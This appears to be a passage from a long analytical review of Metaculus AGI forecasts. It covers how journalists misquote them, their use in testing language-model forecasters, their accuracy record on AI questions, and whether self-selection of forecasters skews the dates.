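Reporters can get a date for AGI from Metaculus in a minute, for free. Surveys of AI experts appeared much less often than new Metaculus figures. Roser had three surveys to compare, from 2018, 2019 and 2022. Between surveys, Metaculus was one of the few places where a writer could check whether a new model had changed anyone's expectations, because it had a figure for that day.

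The format also suits news stories. A single date fits in a headline, and the public chart shows how far it has moved, so a writer can report a change without interviewing anyone. The written criteria make the date look more reliable than one from a chief executive who never defines AGI. Writers can also link to the criteria, which may be why so many leave the tests out of their articles.

Metaculus forecasts change every day, so quoted figures soon go out of date. An 80,000 Hours article gave 2031 as the date by which Metaculus users expected a 50% chance of AGI. That text was still online in January 2026, and by late February the date on Metaculus was April 2033. The article dates its figures, so a careful reader wouldn't be misled. An embedded chart would have stayed current but might have contradicted the text around it.

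### Four articles and the questions behind them

The table compares the wording of four articles with what Metaculus had asked or displayed. The most recent, from TechBullion (2026), is useful only as an example of how people misquote the site.

| Article | Wording in the article | Question or figure on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | "human-like AI by 2026" | The median date for one system to pass the four weak AGI tests |
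| Roser, as republished | "how experts see AI developing" | Partly a forecast by 315 users whom Roser calls "not experts in AI" |
| 80,000 Hours | A "mean estimate" five years away | A median, which the article's own text puts at 2031 |
| TechBullion | A "median expert estimate" of 2033 | The median date from users who chose to forecast on the General AI question |

The Decoder's spring 2023 article put the weak question's date in the headline, although it also gave a date of October 2031 for the harder question. The text is more careful than the headline, since it calls the system "weak" and mentions the SAT and the video game. But it also claims that the system should be able to do all the tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, while the question lists only four tasks. For the General AI question, the article says a robot must assemble a car, but Metaculus specifies a one-eighth-scale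 model car.

The Decoder also didn't give a range. The crowd gave even odds on something much narrower than human-like AI. Now that January 2026 has passed without either question resolving, someone who remembers only the headline might think the crowd had confidently predicted human-like AI and been wrong.

Roser's own text avoids most of these mistakes. He explained that Metaculus users are people who put effort into making good forecasts, and he warned that the definitions behind his chart "differ very much". Only the headline described everyone in the chart as an expert, although 315 of the 1,128 people were Metaculus forecasters. The warning about definitions is easy to forget when the dates appear side by side. The Metaculus date of 2040 was for its tests, while half of the experts in the 2022 survey gave a date before 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply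 than human workers. The Metaculus forecasts look far more optimistic, but someone could consistently have chosen both dates.

80,000 Hours is the most critical of the four about the question itself. In its review, the organization calls the definition too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. It adds that the forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. The caption's error, "mean" for "median", matters because the two can be decades apart when some of the probability is on distant dates. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030, 2031, 2045 or 2100, the median would be 2031 and the mean about 2047.

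The TechBullion article has the most serious problems. It opens by claiming that the median expert estimate for AGI was between 2060 and 2070 six years ago and has "collapsed to 2033". The 2033 figure comes from Metaculus. The article doesn't give a source for the earlier range, though it later mentions that Metaculus users had put AGI about 50 years away in 2020. If both figures come from Metaculus, they aren't expert estimates. If the first comes from a survey of researchers, part of the drop comes from comparing researchers with Metaculus users.

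A fair comparison would use the same survey twice. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers' median date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047, which is still 14 years after TechBullion's 2033. TechBullion also cites the 2023 survey, but gives the survey's date as 2040.

TechBullion also has a section on disagreements over what AGI means, with definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it leaves out the four tests behind its own headline number. It reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, which is more detail than The Decoder gave. Like 80,000 Hours, though, it omits the late end of the range, which had been in the mid-2040s a few months earlier. This makes an early arrival look more certain than the forecasters thought it was.

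*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also mistakenly lists Metaculus as a prediction market, along with Manifold and Polymarket. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's work, which concerns the questions people ask on these sites. It matters more in a news story, because readers may wrongly assume that the forecasters will lose money if their forecasts are wrong.

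These problems are not hard to avoid. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* names both AGI questions and gives the day its authors looked up the forecast dates. Adding the interquartile range and a sentence on the tests would take perhaps forty more words.

### Test material for language models

AI researchers also use Metaculus to test whether a language model can forecast. For this they need questions with clear criteria, known answers, and human forecasts to compare with the model's. The questions must also be about events that happened after the model's training data ends, so that the data doesn't contain the answers. Metaculus has thousands of resolved questions with a dated history of the crowd's forecasts.

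*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and compared their Brier scores with those of the crowd and expert forecasters. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than the experts.

Researchers can also judge a model against the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests whether models change their forecasts by the right amount when they see news. It compares each model's change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The outcome is a poor guide to the right amount, because a sensible forecaster might move from 60% to 65% on an event that never happens.

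The researchers chose yes/no questions with at least 100 forecasts and looked for new comments, which they took as a sign that something had happened. For each comment, they searched the previous week's news and kept the article that matched it best, which produced 1,613 pairs of questions and articles. They asked models for a probability as of the question's date, then again as of the article's date with the article included. The models' probabilities changed much less than the crowd's.

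The comparison isn't quite fair, because the crowd could have read every story published between the two dates, while the model got one news item. Suppose a crowd went from 40% to 65% over three months of steady news, and a model given only the last headline went from 40% to 45%. The model would look unresponsive even if five points was the right reaction to that headline. The crowd's forecast can also change because of who forecast most recently. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

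Another weakness of tests on resolved questions is that a model with a search tool may find articles that give away the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, gives this as one reason to doubt several claims that AI matches superforecasters. In one comparison it covers, on 177 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score was 0.0999 and the crowd's was 0.0952, so the crowd was slightly better. The model beat the crowd only after a statistical correction to its probabilities, which lowered its score to 0.0934.

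Some researchers have stopped relying on forecasting sites for training questions. Chandak and colleagues complain that people write too few questions, and that a model can often answer yes/no questions correctly by luck, so training rewards bad reasoning. Each site's questions also lean towards certain subjects, in Metaculus's case technology. Chandak and colleagues instead had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles, and kept 52,183 questions. That is more than twice as many as Metaculus had asked by July 2026, although software presumably checks questions less thoroughly than moderators do.

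### Rivals in 2026

Metaculus now has competition as a source of AI forecasts. In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the participants' forecasts and 1.7 million words of their written reasons. The panel gives journalists a regular source of views collected directly from experts.

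The panel is less useful for following opinion from week to week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth round, the first to repeat a question from round one. By then both Metaculus AGI questions had been running for more than five years, and their forecasts could change on any day.

Prediction markets offer prices backed by real money. TechBullion reports that in January 2026 traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and that traders on Polymarket put AGI by 2027 at 9%. Each price is for one event and one deadline, so neither gives a median date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest*, Scott Alexander argues that Polymarket usually does worse than Metaculus, but admits that he hadn't managed to arrange a fair comparison. He also runs a contest with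 Metaculus, so he isn't a neutral judge.

RAND's own public forecasting site has a question about AGI that can be resolved without testing a machine. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* depended on whether a government officially announced by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country. This is much easier to settle than the Metaculus questions, but an official could make the announcement for political reasons.

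AI forecasters may be a bigger threat to Metaculus as a source, because anyone can ask them about anything. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten post criticized prediction markets and Metaculus for covering only a small sample of general-interest questions, and for disputes over resolution criteria that make them frustrating to use. But the same post cites Metaculus Cup results as evidence that AI forecasters are good. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, also uses Metaculus to compare AI systems with people.

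Metaculus is still central because it has the longest-running public AGI forecasts that change daily, and because people use it to judge newer forecasters. It was probably the best available substitute for regular expert opinion until 2025, but the panel is now a better source for expert opinion.

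## How accurate the AI forecasts have been

Neither AGI question has resolved, so nobody can score the AGI dates yet. For now, readers can only judge them by Metaculus's record on other questions, which is good overall but considerably weaker on AI.

### The overall record

The usual measure of accuracy on yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average.

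Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster doesn't score zero. If events with a 30% chance get forecasts of 30%, the average score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. For events with probability p, the average is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a 10% chance. A low score can therefore mean that the forecasters were good or that the questions were easy.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that on 13 March 2023, Metaculus's track-record page showed an average score of 0.126 for the community prediction over the whole time that questions were open. A perfectly calibrated crowd would get that score if it gave every event a chance of about 15% or 85%. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a score of 0.084 on 568 yes/no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters each.

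Spiro was comparing the crowd with language models, which might have seen some of the answers in training, so Spiro excluded the questions that three models all got right with very high confidence. The crowd scored 0.100 on the remaining 414 questions. It probably did worse on these because many of the excluded questions were easy for everyone.

About 70% of the yes/no questions on the site's main feed resolve as no, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Someone who knew this could forecast 30% on every question and score 0.21. That makes 0.21 a fairer standard than 0.25, and the crowd still beats it easily. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information* compared the crowd with simple rules based on how other questions in the same categories had resolved, and found that the crowd did much better. The community prediction has also ranked in the top ten on the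 site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

The track-record page also has a calibration curve, which groups forecasts by probability and plots how often the events in each group happened. With perfect calibration, the points would lie on a diagonal line, apart from random variation. Yuan and colleagues report a close match over the past five years, with roughly half of the points within a 90% interval around the line. Good calibration would put about 90% of the points within such an interval, so half would indicate poor calibration. They may have meant 50% intervals, which Metaculus used when it examined its AI questions in 2023 and which would contain about half of the points if the forecasts were well calibrated.

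### Late forecasts flatter the record

By default, the track-record page scores the forecast that was in place when each question resolved. If a crowd gives a product launch a 50% chance from January to November, then 98% on the day the company announces it, the final forecast scores 0.0004. But anyone making plans in March had only the 50% forecast. Scoring at resolution lowers the community prediction's score from 0.126 to 0.092. Visitors can choose the other setting, but they need to know why the choice matters.

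The table gives the community prediction's Brier scores at different times before resolution, using track-record figures from around the same time. The number of questions is in brackets.

| Time before resolution | All yes/no questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| One month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| Six months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| One year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
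| Three years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| Five years | 0.278 (8) | – |

A year ahead, the Metaculus crowd did slightly worse on AI questions than someone who always said 50%, but there were only 13 questions. If scores on individual questions typically differ from the average by about 0.2, luck alone could easily move the average of 13 questions by 0.05 or more.

The rows also cover different questions, because only a question that was open for three years can have a three-year-old forecast. Long-running questions resolve "no" more often, which makes a low score easier to get. This may explain why the crowd seems to do better at three years than at one. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* accounts for this by plotting the crowd's scores beside the scores a perfectly calibrated crowd would expect.

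### What the early reviews of AI questions found

The three most detailed reviews of Metaculus's AI forecasts appeared between 2021 and 2023. They are now outdated because nearly all the forecasts they cover came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but nobody seems to have published a comparable review since.

Dillon (2021) collected 259 AI questions for Rethink Priorities in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, so that late forecasts wouldn't inflate the measured accuracy.

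Forty-one of the resolved questions were about whether a development would happen by a deadline, which was always less than a year away and typically about 11 weeks away. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203. Its probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. Dillon calculated that if the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. The true chance is higher, because a general slowdown in AI would delay many of these developments at once. He called the result weak evidence that forecasters expected things to happen too soon.

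The Brier score is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 41 developments, 11 happened, so someone who entered 30% on every question would have scored 0.197, slightly better than the crowd. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because nobody knew in advance how many would happen. Still, the crowd seems to have gained very little from what it knew about each question.

On questions with a numeric answer, the crowd was overconfident rather than biased. Of the 16 answers, eight showed faster progress than forecasters expected and eight showed slower. Only two fell inside the crowd's interquartile range, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, a result this low would occur about once in 480 times. The two questions whose answers fell inside the range both asked how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year,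 which is easy to project from earlier years. Other forecasts failed for reasons largely unrelated to AI, such as a surge in the price of graphics chips caused by bitcoin mining.

### Why early resolutions mislead

Dillon also looked at 41 questions about when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. In five of those six, the crowd had given the event less than a 25% chance of happening that early. This might suggest that the forecasters had badly underestimated AI.

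It would be wrong, or at least premature, to conclude from the resolved questions that the crowd predicts events too late, because the events that take longer don't have scores yet. Suppose a site opens 100 date questions in 2020, and its forecasters correctly give each event a 25% chance of happening by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2030. In 2025, about 25 questions will have resolved, all before their median date of 2030. A reviewer who looked only at those would find that the crowd had predicted every event too late, even though its forecasts were perfect.

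Dillon addressed this by including the unresolved questions and counting how many the crowd would have expected to resolve by then. The crowd had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance. Its probabilities implied that at least 5.75 of these, and more likely about seven, would have resolved, but only four had. By this count, the crowd seemed to have expected events slightly too early rather than much too late. Dillon was cautious about this result because the sample was small and users' comments suggested that one of the open questions should already have resolved.

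Leaving overdue questions unresolved can also distort the sample. The person who wrote many of the unresolved AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't. Those questions might have changed the result in either direction.

### Metaculus's defence and the tournament

In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* called the crowd's performance on AI close to random, citing a Brier score of 0.237 from the track-record page. Metaculus (2023) responded two months later with a staff analysis that counted more questions as being about AI, 64 in all. On these, the community prediction scored 0.207, and the older Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their records, scored 0.182.

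Metaculus argued that 0.207 is far from chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a worse score on any event with a true chance between 30% and 70%, and AI questions may be hard. In a simulation where the crowd's average probabilities were exactly right, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The results are therefore compatible with good calibration, but with only 64 questions, they are also compatible with fairly poor calibration. Also, 0.25 is a low standard. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, someone who gave every yes/no AI question in its sample the average rate of yes answers would have scored 0.232.

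The defence is stronger on the 88 questions whose answers were numbers or dates. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for whether the answer will fall below each possible threshold. The community prediction got 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the whole range. One of the analysts added in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, much as Dillon had found. A reader pointed out that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in judging its own product, and asked for the data. The analyst pointed to the site's API and offered to share the code.

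The third review concerns a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed, and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though that could have been chance.

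Prieto doubted that all of these measured AI progress well. One set of questions was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. If you give those questions less weight, the benchmark results matter more, and they suggest that the crowd expected slower progress than occurred.

The tournament forecasts were also not very accurate. On a logarithmic scale where a flat curve scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numeric and date questions. Some of that gap may come from how question writers chose the ranges, because a flat curve is easier to beat when the range is very wide. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than a flat curve. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be very wrong, and the true value fell in the bottom tenth of their distribution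 more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

The reviews suggest that the direction of the error depends on what the forecast development requires. Research groups compete to raise benchmark scores, so a possible improvement usually arrives quickly. Many other developments also require someone to publish a result, buy equipment or run a test. Dillon found cases where performance hadn't improved, seemingly because nobody had tried, and one where a system apparently met the technical requirements but nobody had submitted it to a journal, as the question required. The AGI questions combine both kinds of condition, so the crowd's underestimation of benchmarks is not enough reason to move the AGI dates earlier.

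### Forecasters in general since 2022

The more recent evidence is mostly about other forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

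A survey about 2025 had more mixed results. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people gave forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so later respondents knew more than earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the pooled forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts the revenue forecasts at about half the true figure. Like Metaculus users, the respondents chose to take part. They may also have expected unusually fast progress, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track the view that automated AI research will cause a surge in capabilities.

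Todd makes the strongest case that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 he scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself. He doesn't list Metaculus's community prediction among them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

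Some forecasts were far too low. Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

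Scoring end-of-2026 forecasts in October produces a milder version of the bias that affects date questions. A forecast can be proven too low as soon as the figure passes it, but it can't be proven too high until the end of December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies could still prove too high. This bias is much too small to explain the FrontierMath misses, but the scores for closer forecasts may change by January.

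Metaculus users plausibly underestimated recent benchmark progress too, since they did so in the tournament and have access to the same information as everyone else. Their AGI forecasts don't clearly show the same bias. In spring 2023, the median date for weak AGI was January 2026, and that question was still open in October 2026. So far, the forecast looks too early, but this is very weak evidence because it is a single event that forecasters gave an even chance of happening by then. The question might also still resolve to an earlier date.

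### From short questions to AGI dates

People who defend the AGI dates often argue that Metaculus forecasts are well calibrated on questions that have resolved, and that the AGI questions are similar to those. They conclude that the AGI dates deserve a similar level of trust.

Metaculus's forecasts have been well calibrated across the site as a whole, but less so on AI. Even well-calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If 30% of the site's questions resolve as yes, someone who enters 30% on every question is perfectly calibrated but gives readers no help in judging which ones will. Metaculus has warned that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on a specific one.

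The second premise is harder to defend, partly because the forecasts look so far ahead. Dillon's yes/no questions lasted weeks or months, while forecasters on the General AI question were looking a decade or more ahead when it opened in 2020. By early 2023, Metaculus had only eight yes/no questions for which it could score forecasts made five years before resolution, and the crowd did worse on those than if it had always forecast 50%.

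The forecasts' scores don't clearly get worse when questions take longer to resolve. Prieto found no difference between questions that resolved less than a year after closing and those that took about two years, but his estimate leaves room for a large effect. If he measured time in days, which seems likely, his margin of error includes a loss of up to 0.7 points per year, as much as the forecasts' entire average score. The General AI median is now only four years away, but that is still about twice as long as the slower questions took to resolve.

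Forecasters also get less direct feedback on AGI. Someone who forecasts elections or monthly inflation regularly finds out how wrong they were and can adjust, but nobody has yet found out how far off their AGI forecasts are. A defender could answer that related questions provide plenty of feedback, and Todd offers some support for this. He says that his early forecasts were too low partly because he expected progress to fall back towards its older, slower trend. He also hadn't appreciated that a benchmark score going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. This kind of learning should also help with forecasting AGI dates, but only with the part that depends on benchmarks.

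AGI would also be new, whereas most of the site's record comes from fairly ordinary events. Forecasters who lean towards things staying as they are will do well when 70% of questions resolve as no, but that habit could be a serious handicap when something unprecedented is on the way. Something similar may have happened with forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

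The AGI questions involve exams, programming problems, a conversation and a model car, and forecasters have experience with tests like these. A date forecast can also allow for surprises with a wide range, which a single date in a survey cannot do. But the crowd has done badly with wide ranges, since only two of Dillon's 16 numeric answers landed in the middle half of the forecast.

Finally, most resolved questions have clearer criteria than the AGI questions. Administrators can look up an inflation figure in minutes, but someone has to stage a two-hour Turing test, and a committee may have to decide whether a system qualifies. Forecasters who have read the criteria can add time for delays and disputes, but they have little to base the estimate on. The closest precedents are the AI questions where nobody tried the task or the paperwork was missing, and up to 40 overdue questions that their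 author never got round to resolving.

Of these problems, overconfidence has the clearest practical consequence. The General AI forecast gives a 50% chance that the date falls between March 2028 and October 2036. If the crowd's date ranges are too narrow, as its numeric ranges were, the chance that the date falls outside those years is higher than 50%. It is much harder to tell from the record whether it would be earlier or later.

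## Who the forecasters are and whom they represent

The accuracy record doesn't show whether the AGI dates are too early or too late, so critics often focus on who made the forecasts. They suspect that Metaculus users are mostly young men in technology who expect AI to transform the world soon, and that the median forecast reflects this outlook as much as the evidence. This description of the users is plausible, but very little data exists to check it.

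### What is known about them

*On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) analysed forecasts from a Metaculus tournament on COVID-19. Orr put the site's community at about 15,000 people and noted that Metaculus collects no demographic data on them. He also couldn't get a summary of the participants' past accuracy.

Metaculus' *Privacy policy* lists the information the site has about its users, including the country of their internet connection and, for some, the name and industry of their company. The site could therefore count its forecasters by country, though this wouldn't show their age, sex or reasons for joining.

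*Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results* (christian, 2023) summarizes a survey of Metaculus users, the site's first such survey in nearly three years. christian, who works for Metaculus, had invited people to take part and announced the findings in April 2023. The summary is about features, such as the multiple-choice questions that many users wanted. It doesn't mention respondents' age, sex, country or profession, or give the number of respondents or the response rate. The full results are in a separate file.

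Astral Codex Ten has much more information about its readers. *ACX Survey Results 2022* reports 7,341 responses, and about 7,000 respondents let the blog publish their answers. Because any reader could take the survey, its response rate is unclear. More importantly, only some of these readers forecast on Metaculus, and those who do may not be typical of the rest.

The blog's contest on the events of 2022 provides slightly more relevant evidence about Metaculus's forecasters, because its 508 entrants were forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* (2023) describes some of the top performers, including an Amazon data scientist, a member of Oslo's city council, and a manual labourer who had dropped out of high school and never forecast before. This group is more varied than the stereotype suggests, but the winners aren't a representative sample of the entrants, and Metaculus didn't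 join the contest until the following year.

Metaculus users are probably mostly men, though nobody seems to have published a count. The evidence comes from other forecasting groups. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares AI systems with human forecasters, cites figures showing that the Good Judgment Project's recruits were 83% men and 74% US citizens, with an average age of 40. When the Forecasting Research Institute advertised for research analysts, about 80% of the applicants were men, according to *Forecasting could use more gender diversity*, a post by a member of its staff.

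### How much a few people do

*Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) counts over two million forecasts on Metaculus by "thousands of active users". If there were 10,000 users, they would have made an average of over 200 forecasts each. This average can be very misleading, because a few people make most of the forecasts.

The number of forecasts each person makes can be uneven, as Orr's tournament data show. After he removed unusable entries, 39 people had made 401 forecasts, an average of about ten each, but the median was three. The 20 least active people therefore made at most 60 forecasts between them, and the other 19 made at least 85% of the total.

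That was a small tournament about an epidemic, so the split on the AGI questions could be quite different. Heavy users also don't necessarily make the pooled forecast worse. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* concluded that prolific forecasters seem to be an important reason the community prediction is accurate.

The mix of forecasters also varies between questions. Dillon's *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* analyzed 626 yes/no questions and found that doubling the number of forecasters was associated with an improvement of only about 0.012 in the Brier score, and the data were compatible with no improvement. Dillon suggested that forecasts on questions with few participants might be surprisingly accurate because the people who answer them are the site's most active users, who tend to forecast well.

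If he is right, the obscure AI questions and the famous ones attract different forecasters, and a single survey of Metaculus users wouldn't describe both groups. The 28 people who forecast American employment after AGI are probably mostly regulars. The 1,900 who forecast on the most popular AGI question must include many who came for that question or for a contest and rarely forecast anything else.

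### Three meanings of "representative"

People who call Metaculus forecasters unrepresentative can mean that the forecasters differ from the public, that they differ from AI researchers, or that the date they predict isn't what well-informed people would conclude from the evidence. One of these complaints can be true when another is false.

An opinion poll aims to represent the public, but Metaculus doesn't claim to measure public opinion. Its *FAQ* defines forecasting as "a systematic practice of attempting to answer questions about future events". *Forecasting could use more gender diversity* comes closest to complaining that forecasters don't represent the public. It argues that a field that fails to attract half the population will have trouble becoming relevant, and that quality suffers because the field also loses half of the available talent.

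A representative sample of the public is hard to get. *ForecastBench* surveyed 500 people as its sample of the general public. About 53% were men, close to their share of the population, but 75% were under 35.

Some news articles treat Metaculus users as AI experts, as TechBullion did when it called the General AI date a "median expert estimate". Critics reply that the forecasters aren't experts. Some AI researchers almost certainly forecast on the site, but nobody has published how many. Experts don't always take part when invited. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) reports forecasts from 442 users on six Metaculus questions. The researchers also sent personal emails to specialists in modelling infectious diseases, but only one told them that they had submitted a forecast.

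The complaint about judgement matters most to anyone who wants to know when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours seems to have it in mind when it warns that the forecasters are unusually interested in AI. So does a commenter on the gender-diversity post, who thinks you can forecast slightly better than the Metaculus community by allowing for the biases it shares with other "extremely online" groups. He suspects that the male-heavy membership partly explains these biases.

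A skewed membership matters here only if it biases the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten looked for traits that predicted accuracy in its 2022 contest and found almost none. When the organisers compared ranks, so that a few terrible entries couldn't distort the result, liberals did no better than conservatives and older people did no better than younger ones. LessWrong users weren't significantly more accurate than anyone else.

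That is reassuring about age and politics on questions such as whether the Dow Jones would end the year above 35,000, but much less so about AGI. There, critics worry about a trait that directly affects the answer, since people who joined because they expect AGI soon will tend to enter early dates.

### The selection argument

The argument that self-selection makes the pooled date too early starts from the premise that people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join Metaculus, forecast on its AI questions, and return to update their forecasts. Because the pooled date gives more weight to recent forecasts, it would mostly reflect these people's opinions and therefore be too early.

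People who expect AGI soon are probably keener to take part, since someone who thinks it is 50 years away has less reason to spend an evening forecasting it. But some sceptics enjoy arguing with enthusiasts, and others join for the politics questions and answer the AI ones while they are there.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides a small test. It asked whether world output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, which many people think would require very powerful AI. Only some of the participants answered during the tournament, but a survey afterwards put the same question to many more of them. These are the median answers that Hadshar reports in her analysis with the institute, with the number of people in brackets:

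| Group | Answered during the tournament | Answered in the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| Experts in the field | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

When people chose which questions to answer in the tournament, the experts who picked this one expected more from AI than their colleagues did. The superforecasters showed no such difference. This pattern is consistent with interest in AI affecting which experts took part but not which superforecasters did. However, the expert samples are tiny, and some people may have changed their minds or put less effort into the survey, which offered no rewards.

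There is even less evidence on whether people with early dates update more often. Those who follow AI news have more occasions to update. People with early dates also have to revise sooner, because someone who said 2026 needs a new date by the end of that year if the event hasn't happened, while someone who said 2060 can leave the forecast alone for decades. But the new date will be later than 2026, so frequent updates by people with early dates don't always pull the median earlier. Metaculus keeps forecast histories and could easily check whether people with early dates update more often.

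Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so on a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 59 or so have half the total weight.

Frequent updates by enthusiasts could move the median date by two or three years. Suppose a fifth of the forecasters are enthusiasts who update so often that they have half the weight. They give general AI a 70% chance of arriving by 8 November 2030, the actual median date in October 2026, and everyone else gives it 30%. The pooled chance is then 50%. If every forecaster had equal weight, it would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38%. On the present forecast curve, that 12-point drop would move the median to about 2033.

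These numbers are invented, but even the fairly extreme imbalance they describe produces a shift of only about three years. So the extra activity of enthusiasts is unlikely to explain, on its own, why Metaculus users expect AGI in the early 2030s and some other groups expect it around 2050. Most of that difference would have to come from who joins Metaculus or how the questions are worded.

The conclusion that the date is too early also depends on enthusiasts being wrong. If regular AI forecasters predict earlier dates than other users, that shows only that the community prediction is earlier than the average user's opinion, and the average user may have thought very little about AI.

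Forecasters with less interest in AI can be less accurate about it, as the 2022 tournament showed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters, who were not selected for an interest in AI, gave an average chance of 9.7% to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave it 24.6%. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

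### What defenders reply

Defenders of the AGI dates can point out that a crowd can be accurate without representing anyone. In the 2022 Astral Codex Ten contest, the simple average of all 508 entries beat 84% of entrants, matching the median superforecaster. The average of twelve superforecasters' entries beat 97%.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, tested whether a more select group would improve the community prediction. For each yes/no question, it pooled only the forecasts of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best past records. On average, these small groups almost always did worse than the whole crowd. Removing the forecasters with the worst records also made the result slightly worse.

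One possible explanation for the result is that newcomers start with a low reputation score, so removing the "worst" forecasters may mostly have removed new people, whose forecasts were recent. One commenter suspected that recency explained the whole result, because the best forecasters might leave old forecasts in place while others update theirs. The analysis also left out date questions, which its author thought could behave very differently.

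The contests and yes/no questions also can't rule out a shared mistake about AGI among Metaculus users, because a crowd could share a strong bias about AI without sharing one about elections or inflation.

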